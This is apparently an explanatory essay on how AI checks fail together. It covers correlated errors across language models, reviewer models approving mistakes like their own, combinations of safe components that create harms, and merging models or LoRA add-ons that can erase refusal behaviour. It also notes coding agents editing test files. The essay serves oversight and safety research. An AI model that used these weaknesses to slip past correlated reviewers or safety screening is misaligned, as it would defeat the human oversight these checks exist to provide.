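In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many inputs as independence would predict. Some students had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made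 different errors that affected the same difficult inputs. The shared cause can therefore lie in the problem itself, even when the programmers have no contact.

No input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. An all-or-nothing β would have described these programs poorly, though better than an assumption of independence.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared teams of agents, ran a much larger test on AI models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions and looked only at those that both models in a pair got wrong, because two correct models always agree. If two models' errors are unrelated, they should often choose different wrong answers.

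| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models, but lineage records might have revealed one if one exists.

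Using a different vendor reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. When both models were wrong, a typical pair with neither in common still agreed roughly 40% of the time, three times the chance level. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for developer and architecture.

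Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models will tend to choose it even if they share no other cause of error. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both choose the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. These percentages also can't be used as values of β, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the reliability of a pair of checks depends on how often both are wrong.

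Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that addresses this. It compares observed agreement with the agreement that independence would produce:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If the results instead match on 91%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, more than five times the rate under independence.

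Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

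Both papers date from 2025 and relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, so they provide little direct evidence about coding agents in late 2026. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reported shared errors within and between model families in a test of 18 models from six families. There is good evidence for dependence, but no reliable value of β for two coding agents working on the same software.

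Decision-makers with similar blind spots are more likely to all reject the same person. In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had language models rank real résumés for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

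Some of those rejections are correct, because good models should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also compared 20 models' ratings with human ratings on a sample of résumés, and the models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated. But a harsh human rating would make every model look too generous, so part of that correlation may come from the human ratings.

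### When one model checks another

A shared mistake is especially harmful when one model reviews another's work, because the reviewer may approve the errors it would have made. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used this way overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the overestimate was often largest for models from the same company.

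In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Part of this correlation reflected accuracy, since better models are more similar to good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

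Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the favourable marks. To test that directly, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The 2026 audit of 18 models also found that stronger dependence was associated with more approval of wrong answers. Giving less weight to judges that depended on one another led to more accurate verdicts than a simple majority vote.

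This matters to companies such as Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code and an automated Claude reviewer reads each change. The reviewer may overlook some of the faults that Claude tends to introduce. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, even though they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. So the setting of a review can matter as well as the model. A clinic could give the proposal to a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it.

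Repeating a review tends to help less each time, because the faults that survive are the hard ones. Suppose a clinic has 100 faults. A reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of 90 of them on any pass, but never catches the other ten:

| Pass | Faults before the pass | Faults remaining | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 19 | 81% |
| 2 | 19 | 10.9 | 43% |
| 3 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 7% |

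Someone who measured only the first pass and assumed the passes were independent would expect fewer than one fault to remain after three passes, but about ten remain.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* gives a general limit. Let p0 be the share of proposals that are correct before review and b the share of faults that the reviewer never catches. If correct proposals always pass, the share of approved proposals that are correct can never exceed

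p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0) × b)

With 80% of proposals correct at the start and b = 10%, the limit is 97.6%, however many times the reviewer repeats the check.

Even a single reviewer can be a common cause of errors across several proposals. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a training method in which a model writes a group of answers to one prompt and a verifier scores each of them. The verifier's errors were not independent within a group, so it may get whole groups right or wrong together. The paper doesn't separate this dependence from differences in prompt difficulty. It argues that a majority vote among more verifiers would not address the problem. A vote could still make wrong verdicts rarer if the verifiers err on different prompts, but the remaining errors might be just as clustered. For the clinic, ten approvals of similar proposals by the same reviewer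 may provide little more assurance than one.

### Measuring shared misses

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Definitions* page advises organisations to measure correlation instead of assuming independence. The clinic could do this by planting known faults in test proposals. Gooen suggests comparing check B's miss rate on the faults that check A missed with B's overall miss rate. In the earlier example, B misses 1% of all faults but about 10.8% of those that A missed.

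His sample code instead divides the number of faults that both checks miss by the number that at least one misses. That ratio isn't zero for independent checks. Two that each miss half of all faults would score 0.33, which his table classes as moderate correlation.

Good checks also need to be tested on many faults, because they rarely miss the same one. Among 1,000 planted faults, the two checks in the example would both miss only about one on average, and the clinic would have a 34% chance of seeing no joint misses. With 10,000 planted faults, it could expect about 11, compared with one if the checks were independent.

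Few clinics could prepare that many realistic faults, so they would also have to learn from real ones. When a fault gets past both checks, engineers can record which model wrote the proposal, which models reviewed it, and which prompts and tests they shared. If the same model or test keeps appearing, it is a likely common cause that the clinic can remove.

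## Harms that arise only from the combination

The clinic's leak is an interaction, an effect that occurs only when two or more components are present together. P1 writes contact details to the folder, and P2 sends the folder to the support firm. Both worked as intended, so removing a common cause would not have stopped the leak.

The clinic can put a number on an interaction. Let R(X) be the expected loss that the proposals in X add to the system. Then

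I(A, B) = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B)

For P1 and P2, I is the leak's assumed cost of €50,000. I can also be negative. Suppose A opens a booking page to the public, with an expected loss of €1,000, and B adds a login that keeps outsiders out and has no expected loss of its own. Their combined expected loss is zero, so I is −€1,000. For components that merely tend to fail at the same time, I is zero as long as the loss when both fail is the sum of their separate losses.

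The difficult term is R(A and B). If each reviewer looked at one proposal, nobody has estimated it.

### Three forms of interaction

Two parts can jointly enable a harm, each supplying something the other lacks. P1 supplies the contact details and P2 the way out of the clinic.

One part can also break an assumption that another relies on. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service that reads prices from a database. One AI agent adds a cache, which stores recent answers, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes a stored price whenever that price changes. A second agent, working from the same original code, adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. A customer looks up a price of 100, and the cache stores it. The new function then cuts the price to 80, but the next customer still sees 100. The cache works only if every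 update deletes the stored price, and the new function doesn't do this because the code the second agent started from had no cache.

Finally, several parts can together use up a safety margin that no single part would use up alone. Suppose the clinic's database accepts 100 connections at once, and normal traffic peaks at 60. Each of five new proposals adds up to 9 connections. Any four could raise the peak to 96, but all five could raise it to 105, and the database would start refusing connections. Testing every combination of up to four proposals would not reveal the problem.

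These forms overlap. P2's reviewer assumed that the folder held only logs, so the leak also involves a broken assumption. But an engineer would find each form of harm differently. An ordinary test can catch the wrong price because the program gives a wrong answer. The leak produces no wrong answer, so finding it requires a rule about where contact details may go. Finding the overloaded database requires a running total of connections.

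### Spera's model of capabilities

Cosimo Spera of Minerva CQ, a customer-service AI company, has developed a mathematical model that fits jointly enabled harms well. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) describes a system as a set of capabilities, which are nodes, and a set of rules, which are arrows between them. Each rule has one or more inputs and one or more outputs, and it fires only when all its inputs are present. Mathematicians call this structure a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several nodes.

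The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is every capability the system can reach from A. The computation starts with A, applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the outputs, and repeats until nothing new appears. The designer lists a set of forbidden capabilities, F, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

For the clinic, four rules are enough:

```
P1 → details in folder
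P2 → folder sent outside
details in folder + folder sent outside → leak
folder sent outside + P3 → hourly transfer
```

The only forbidden capability is the leak. The closures are:

| Accepted proposals | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | Details in folder | Nothing | Yes |
| P2 | Folder sent outside | Nothing | Yes |
| P1, P3 | Details in folder | Nothing | Yes |
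| P2, P3 | Folder sent outside | Hourly transfer | Yes |
| P1, P2 | Details in folder, folder sent outside | Leak | No |
| P1, P2, P3 | Details in folder, folder sent outside | Leak, hourly transfer | No |

Spera's central theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof needs only three nodes, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule:

u1 + u2 → f

The closure of {u1} is {u1}, because the rule is missing an input, and likewise the closure of {u2} is {u2}. Both sets are therefore safe. The closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

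This can't happen if every rule has a single input, as in an ordinary graph of arrows from node to node. Anything reachable from A and B together is then reachable from one node in A or one node in B, so

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

and two safe sets always have a safe union. An engineer who draws the clinic's system with ordinary arrows can show that the leak depends on both P1 and P2, but a program that simply follows the arrows would treat either one as enough. The program needs to know that the leak requires both.

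The more inputs a rule has, the more ways a harm can be divided among parts that are safe separately. A rule's k inputs can be split into two groups in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is one way for two inputs and 15 for five.

The model suits the other forms of interaction less well. It can express the price error as a rule with two inputs, the cache and the direct update. But it cannot add up connections, so it needs a separate rule for every group of proposals that overloads the database. With 20 proposals that each add 9 connections, any five overload the database, so the model needs 15,504 rules, one for each group of five.

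Adding a capability can also never make a system safer in this model. If the clinic accepted a proposal to delete contact details before each transfer, the closure would still contain the leak until somebody rewrote the rules. The closure shows only that a leak is possible, not how likely it is or how much harm it would do.

### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. Among the clinic's proposals, {P1, P2} is the only one. The set {P1, P2, P3} is unsafe but not minimal, because it stays unsafe without P3.

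A system is unsafe exactly when it contains all the members of at least one minimal unsafe set. A program with a complete list of these sets can therefore check a new system against each set in turn. For a list of 1,000 pairs, that takes at most 2,000 lookups.

Bernstein's *capability matrix* works like a list with a single entry. Bernstein is a tool for running AI agents. Its matrix records whether each of an agent's tools can reach private data, bring in untrusted content or communicate with the outside world, and it reports a violation when the tools together do all three. In one sample, an agent can comment on GitHub issues, fetch web pages and read files:

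| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub comments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Web fetcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| File reader | Yes | No | No |

The matrix flags all three tools together, but the minimal unsafe sets are pairs. The web fetcher is enough for a violation when combined with either the file reader or the GitHub tool. Removing the web fetcher would break both pairs, but removing the file reader would still leave the web fetcher and the GitHub tool.

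Computing a complete list of minimal unsafe sets can be much harder than using it, because the list can be enormous. Suppose a harm requires ten steps and either of two components can perform each step. Those 20 components form 2^10, or 1,024, such sets. With 30 steps and 60 components, there are more than a billion.

There is a fast way to decide whether a given set belongs on the list. The method computes the set's closure to confirm that it is unsafe, then removes each member in turn and confirms that the rest is safe. A set of ten needs eleven closures, each taking time roughly proportional to the size of the rules. Spera claims instead that this decision is coNP-complete, which would put it in a class of problems with no known fast solutions. That claim would be true only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

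The clinic doesn't strictly need the list either. If it knows the rules, it can compute the closure of the whole system whenever it accepts a proposal. Writing the rules is harder. The calculation above found the leak only because one of the rules already described it. A more general rule, such as "contact details in any location + that location sent outside → leak", would help because it covers folders nobody has thought about yet.

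### Problems in Spera's evidence and proofs

The theorem about safe sets is correct but modest. It proves that a dangerous combination can exist but does not show how often one does. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known, and claims only the first formal proof for this kind of model. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, he reduces the phenomenon to the behaviour of a single "and" rule in an established logic language. He has a commercial interest in the work, including a provisional patent on the method. Spera, Agrawal and De Maria (2026) apply the model to customer service, their company's field.

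The most prominent statistic is that 383 of 900 records of AI systems using tools, or 42.6%, contained a step that required several earlier results together. These were ordinary dependencies. In one of the model's examples, a travel assistant can book a flight only after it has both a price and visa clearance. The figure suggests that rules with several inputs are common, but it doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous.

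Spera later describes the 42.6% as a share of sessions in a telecoms deployment, although the records came from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. He also describes a second figure, 38.2%, as the share of sessions with joint requirements in which two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden. The original experiment measured how often a planning program started a step before all its inputs were ready, a scheduling error that can happen even when nothing is forbidden.

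A later application to recorded conversations has the same weakness. *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) extracted 34 rules, 25 of them with more than one input, from a collection of customer dialogues. Its example of two safe sets with an unsafe union treats a completed hotel booking as the forbidden outcome. The mathematics works for any outcome the designer forbids, but the example provides no evidence about harm.

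One of the theorems is false. Spera claims that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, which means that each addition brings no more when the system already has other additions than it would have brought without them. The gain from adding a set B to an empty system is the number of capabilities in cl(B). In the three-node example:

- Adding u1 alone gains 1.
- Adding u2 alone gains 1.
- Adding both gains 3, because f comes with them.

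Adding u2 gains 2 instead of 1 once u1 is present, so the returns increase. The same rule that proves the theorem about safe sets therefore disproves this theorem. The claim holds when every rule has a single input, but Spera's proof wrongly extends it to all closures.

The mistake matters because Spera uses the theorem to guarantee that a "greedy" search, which repeatedly picks whichever capability adds the most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose a and b together unlock 100 further capabilities but nothing separately, while c and d each unlock one. A greedy search for two capabilities picks c and d and gains 4, including the two it picked, while picking a and b would gain 102. A safety audit that ranks capabilities by their individual gains could likewise put both halves of a dangerous pair at the bottom.

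Spera did not correct this in his later work, and *Safety as Computation* repeats both the theorem and the guarantee. The result about safe sets doesn't depend on either.

### Can component checks establish that a system is safe?

Spera's theorem supports a common argument against relying on separate reviews:

1. Some harms occur only when several components are present together.
2. A component check examines one component without considering the others.
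3. Such a check can't detect a harm that depends on the others.
4. So passing every component check does not establish that the system is safe.

The first premise needs only one example, such as the clinic, and the third is close to a definition. The second premise accurately describes many reviews, including those of P1 and P2, but a component check doesn't have to work that way.

Suppose the clinic adopts a rule that only logs may go in the shared folder. P1's reviewer would then reject P1, which prevents the leak even though the reviewer hasn't detected it and doesn't know that P2 exists. More generally, if the rules ban at least one member of every minimal unsafe set, no combination of approved components can contain all of any such set. Separate checks at the points where components meet can then establish that the system is safe from the listed harms. Engineers can write such rules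 as contracts between components.

This objection refutes the strongest version of the argument, that no set of component checks could ever be enough. A narrower version still holds, that it is not enough to check only whether each component is harmful by itself.

The protection can be too strict. A ban on contact details in the folder rejects P1 even at a clinic that never sends the folder anywhere. The protection also works only if the list of harmful combinations is complete. Bernstein's rule would miss the clinic's leak, because P1 and P2 involve private data and outside communication but no untrusted content. Once somebody knows about the pair, adding it to the list is easy.

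I think the disagreement is therefore about how many harmful combinations people can identify in advance. A clinic can probably write good rules about patient data leaving the building, since that hazard is familiar. It is less likely to predict that one agent will add a cache next week and another will bypass it.

AI reviewers could search for combinations that nobody has listed, but evidence suggests this is harder for them than judging individual parts. *VLSU*, a benchmark of 8,187 samples, tests whether models can judge the safety of an image and a text together. Eleven models scored above 90% when one part gave a clear signal, but only 20–55% when the answer depended on both. In 34% of the errors on joint cases, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own, so a reviewer can evidently understand both parts and still miss the harm. These percentages may not carry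 over to pairs of code changes, which are a different kind of material.

### Code changes that pass alone and fail together

Software engineers have studied interactions between changes for a long time, because developers often work in parallel. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of interference that this research distinguishes:

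| Kind | What goes wrong when the changes are merged |
| --- | --- |
| Textual | Both changes edit the same lines |
| Syntactic | The merged file is not valid code |
| Build | The files are valid, but the program doesn't compile or link |
| Semantic | The program runs but does the wrong thing |

Git reports textual conflicts and will merge the rest without a warning. The price error is semantic.

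Xia and colleagues built a benchmark to measure interference after a clean merge. They run the same tests on each change alone and on the two together, and count only the new failures:

Δ = the number of tests that fail on the merged code but pass with each change alone

Suppose change A alone fails test 1, change B alone fails test 2, and the merged code fails tests 1, 2 and 3. Then Δ is 1, because test 3 is the only failure that requires both changes.

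The researchers' first measurement overstated the interference between changes. They tested each change only on its own task's tests, but tested the merged code on both tasks' tests. If change B broke one of A's tests on its own, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like an interaction. Some agents had also edited the test files. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the full set of tests every time, almost all the apparent interference disappeared.

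They then ran two experiments on Django, a widely used Python web framework. In the first, they found 417 pairs of past pull requests that changed the same file and merged cleanly, and had an AI model write new solutions to both tasks in each pair. Only 1 of 834 runs had a new failure after the merge. In the second, a script changed the name, required inputs or output type of a real Django function, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The changes merged without textual conflicts, but 105 of 108 runs (97%) had new failures.

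The 97% figure is a poor guide to everyday work, because Xia and colleagues designed the changes to clash. The result of 1 in 834 comes from conditions closer to real development, but it probably understates how often changes clash. Xia and colleagues suggest that the original developers and reviewers had already made these changes compatible. The AI model wrote its solutions from scratch, so that review can't have repaired its code, but the tasks and tests came from changes that had once worked together. The study also excluded pairs with textual conflicts, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. Researchers would need records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it to find the real rate.

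Information about the other change helped a great deal. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 89 of 108 runs when it received a short, accurate description of the script's change. In a simpler experiment with functions added for the purpose, a message of about 130 tokens cut the average number of new failures from 2.50 to 0.04. But each message described a finished change in full, whereas agents working at the same time may know only each other's plans.

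*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a failure during a live project in which GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents each handled part of a larger job. One subagent called another's module with an input that the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed the module. Tests caught this interaction quickly, but Δ is a poor measure of its severity because one mistake caused all 34 failures.

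How the changes are joined can matter too. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared several ways of merging work by two Claude Opus 4.8 agents. When the agents knew about each other, code merged with git passed on 18% of tasks in one set of results and 49% in another. A further model that reconciled the two changes raised these rates to 26% and 57%, though some of the gain may have come from correcting mistakes within a single change rather than problems between the two. When the researchers simply put the two changes one after the other, the agents' awareness of each other raised the pass rate from 10% to 16% in the first set but lowered it from 51% to 46% in the second.

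All this evidence depends on tests, which can reveal only the failures someone wrote a test for. The clinic's leak would have a Δ of zero, because P1 and P2 both do what their tests expect. To catch it, the clinic would need a test that puts a made-up patient in the database and checks whether the patient's details reach the support firm.

Even if every pair of changes works, a failure may still arise from three or more together, as Xia and colleagues point out. Forty-four proposals form 946 pairs but 13,244 groups of three, which is too many to test. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling* reports that lineage information helps in choosing which checks to run first. For the clinic, a shared folder would probably be a better guide to that choice than a shared ancestor.

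### Safety loss in merged models

Models can also interact when developers merge them. The usual method is to average the models' weights:

θ = λ × θ_A + (1 − λ) × θ_B

where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights of the result lie between those of its parents, but its behaviour may not. In a toy model with two weights, let the tendency to refuse harmful requests be w1 × w2. Parent A has weights (1, 1) and parent B has (−1, −1), so both have a tendency of 1. Their average is (0, 0), with a tendency of 0. Two equally safe parents have produced a model that never refuses.

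Real models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay close to it, which makes such a complete cancellation less likely. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten ordinary merges of Llama 2 models still complied with almost no harmful requests when nobody was attacking them. That is good evidence that merging doesn't generally destroy safety training, at least in older models of one family.

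*AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of failures in models merged by simple averaging. The merged models gave technical hints in response to harmful requests and also got worse at ordinary tasks. These examples were chosen to illustrate a method for safer merging, so they don't show how common the failures are.

A merged model can be less safe because one parent was already less safe and the merge diluted the other's training, rather than because the two interacted. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged models trained to follow instructions with their own base models, which lack that training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to near the base model's own. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for the Qwen model.

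The paper also argues that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base model. The measurements are consistent with that, but the toy model shows that averaging doesn't guarantee it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models partway between two parents often score better than both on measures of human preference. It recommends testing merged models directly, because combining weights may create weaknesses that neither parent had.

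The website Failure-First summarises research on "Colluding LoRA", which found that add-ons that pass safety screening separately can produce an unsafe model when combined.

To separate interaction from dilution, a developer could adapt Xia and colleagues' measure by giving both parents and the merged model the same harmful requests and counting those that only the merged model answers. An average score can hide these cases. If each model refuses 95 of 100 requests, their safety scores are identical, even if 3 of the 5 requests that the merged model answers are new failures that both parents refused.

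## Limiting total risk over a long sequence of accepted changes

Testing a change together with the system it will join can reveal interactions between the two, but every test sometimes passes a bad change. If each acceptance has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.6% after 10 acceptances, 63.4% after 100 and 99.3% after 500.

The same formula gives the chance of a fault among components present together, but in a sequence, nobody knows at the start how many changes there will be. People also compare each new change with a system that already includes the earlier ones, so standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them.

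### Summable risk budgets

A risk budget is a fixed limit on total risk. Suppose the clinic wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad change from its agent. If it expected exactly 100 decisions, it could allow a 0.05% chance of error in each, but the 101st would break the limit. A summable budget avoids this by giving each decision a smaller share than the one before. One choice is

α_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

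where δ is the total budget and α_k is the share for the kth decision. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, the shares add up to δ however long the sequence gets.

| Decision | Allowed chance of error | Budget spent so far | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 3.04% | 3.04% | 700 |
| 10th | 0.0304% | 4.71% | 1,620 |
| 100th | 0.000304% | 4.97% | 2,540 |

The last column assumes that each comparison scores +1 when the new version does better and −1 when it does worse, with an average score of 0.1. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can differ from its expected value by chance, which here requires more than 200 × ln(1/α_k) comparisons.

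The hundredth decision gets a ten-thousandth of the first one's allowance but needs only about 3.6 times as many comparisons. If the clinic can run only 700 comparisons each time, the hundredth change must show an average gain of about 0.19 instead of 0.1, so a small improvement that would have passed early on will no longer pass.

The shares limit the chance that a useless change passes, which is different from the chance that an accepted change is useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed changes are useless, and a test passes 5% of the useless ones and 30% of the good ones. The test then accepts 45 useless changes and 30 good ones, so 60% of the accepted changes are useless.

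### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, apply a risk budget to systems that modify themselves. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for most machine learning, so the Statistical Gödel Machine relies on statistical tests instead. It works as follows:

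1. A program, model or person proposes a change to the current version, known as the incumbent.
2. The system screens the proposal with a small, cheap test. A proposal that fails here costs nothing from the budget.
3. For a proposal that passes, the system fixes the exact candidate, the incumbent, the test and the share α_k before it looks at any confirmation data.
4. It compares the two versions on newly drawn cases.
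5. It deducts α_k from the budget, whether or not the candidate passes.
6. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the old version stays, and the next proposal starts from there.

Confirmation needs data that wasn't used in screening, because screening favours candidates that score well by chance. If 20 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, the one with the best screening score will probably look like an improvement.

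In one version of the test, a score starts at 1. The system multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the candidate wins a comparison and by 0.8 whenever it loses, and accepts the candidate if the score reaches 1/α_k at a scheduled check. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α_k is at most α_k. The score must reach 40 when α_k is 2.5%, and about 2,200 when α_k is 0.045%.

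The theorem is that if

P(accept change k | everything before it) ≤ α_k, whenever change k is not an improvement

and the shares add up to at most δ, then the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The proof adds up the shares, so the decisions don't have to be independent. Later proposals can depend on everything the system has learned from earlier ones.

The theorem depends on these conditions:

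- The objective is a number that the system can measure, and an improvement means a higher true average than the incumbent's.
- Nobody chooses or adjusts the candidate, the test or the share after seeing the confirmation results.
- The confirmation cases are a valid sample, given everything that happened earlier.
- Every confirmation that begins uses up its share.

We can conclude that the system probably never gets worse only if the objective also stays the same throughout and people install the version that passed.

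Wu and colleagues show that a system can reuse one pool of test cases if it draws a new random sample after finalizing each candidate. But the guarantee covers only that pool. The system could gradually learn the pool's peculiarities and improve its score without getting better at cases outside it.

### Missed improvements and the cost of checking

Wu and colleagues revised the paper substantially in 2026, and the newer experiments are more careful. In one, a program estimates the areas under 36 curves, and each proposal changes how finely it divides them. The score is the share of curves it gets right to within 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs under each of these rules:

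| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept whatever passes screening | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at a 5% error rate, with no overall budget | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Separate confirmation clearly helped here, but the budget added work without measurable benefit. When the program had to be accurate to within 0.0001, screening alone also made no errors, and the Statistical Gödel Machine used about three times as many comparisons to reach the same score.

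A second experiment used artificial proposals with known effects, over 40 rounds. Some were improvements, some did nothing and some were harmful. The table compares separate 5% tests with the full budget, first when the largest improvements were worth 0.25 and then when they were worth 0.10:

| Average per run, except the first row | Separate tests, 0.25 | Budget, 0.25 | Separate tests, 0.10 | Budget, 0.10 |
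| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with a false acceptance | 3.95% | 0.15% | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Improvements accepted | 5.36 | 5.03 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Improvements missed | 12.39 | 12.72 | 16.44 | 17.43 |
| Comparisons | 5,960 | 7,135 | 6,524 | 6,737 |
| Final score | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The budget cut false acceptances by a factor of about 26, but nearly all the acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Separate tests accepted a harmful change in only one of 2,000 runs, and the budget never accepted one. When improvements were small, the budget also cut the number accepted by three quarters, which made the final score much lower.

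The budget did not cause most of the missed improvements, since separate tests missed 70% of them in the first setting and 93% in the second. A proposal worth 0.10 had a 39% chance of passing the four-comparison screening. It then had a 28.7% chance of passing confirmation at a 5% error rate, or 4.6% at the share left for the tenth confirmation. At that share, its chance of passing both stages was under 2%. A better test would help, but no test limited to 512 comparisons could pass this proposal more than 14.6% of the time at the same share.

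Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier, with a 5% budget and a limit of two confirmations. The first proposal lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. On 25,000 draws from the confirmation pool, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, so the system accepted it. The next proposal scored 0.43 points better in development, but in confirmation it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the system kept the incumbent. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training, so checking doesn't always take most of the computing time. One run with two decisions can't show whether the long-run error rate holds.

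The revision also withdraws some earlier evidence. The first version reported a certified gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. According to the revision, that figure used a mismatched baseline, and the matched comparison gives 1.54 points. The revision also no longer counts a gain on the related CIFAR-10 set as certified.

A more basic flaw was that the original method carried the test score over from one proposal to the next. With a threshold of 10, a good change could raise the score to 50, and a bad change could then lower it to 20 and still pass. The revised simulations reset the score to 1 for each proposal.

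A summable budget may also eventually stop the system from accepting any changes. Wu and colleagues prove that this will happen if there is a limit on how strongly any one confirmation can favour a change, but their bound is far too loose to predict when. Restarting the budget every year would avoid this, but the budget would then limit only the risk within each year. If the years are independent, a 5% annual risk becomes a risk of about 40% over ten years.

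Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a version of this test into a coding agent but leaves it out of the live coding runs because it takes too long. Sengupta also treats the test's safety as an open conjecture when the agent's changes affect the data used to judge it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies changes to the code and prompts around a model, leaves open how to divide limited data between producing changes and checking them.

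### What the bound leaves out

The 5% limit applies to changes that fail to improve a chosen objective. It is not a 5% limit on harm.

Suppose the clinic's objective is to get files to the support firm as quickly as possible. P3, the hourly transfer, improves on that measure, so it should pass. Accepting it would make the leak worse even though the theorem would still be true.

Like expected loss, an average can also hide a rare disaster, such as a change that saves a minute on every appointment but deletes the database once a year. The clinic could include data loss in the objective, but it would need an enormous number of comparisons to observe something that rare.

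The method tests the whole current system with and without the change, so it can catch harmful interactions with existing components that a reviewer who reads only the changed lines might miss. This requires test cases that trigger the interaction and an objective that measures the resulting harm.

### Drift and fixed baselines

Drift is a gradual decline made up of steps that are each small enough to accept. If the acceptance rule allows each version to score up to 0.5 points below the last, 40 versions can lose 20 points without any reviewer breaking the rule. Each half-point loss is also hard to distinguish from noise, because on 1,000 test cases the score of a system that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of almost one point.

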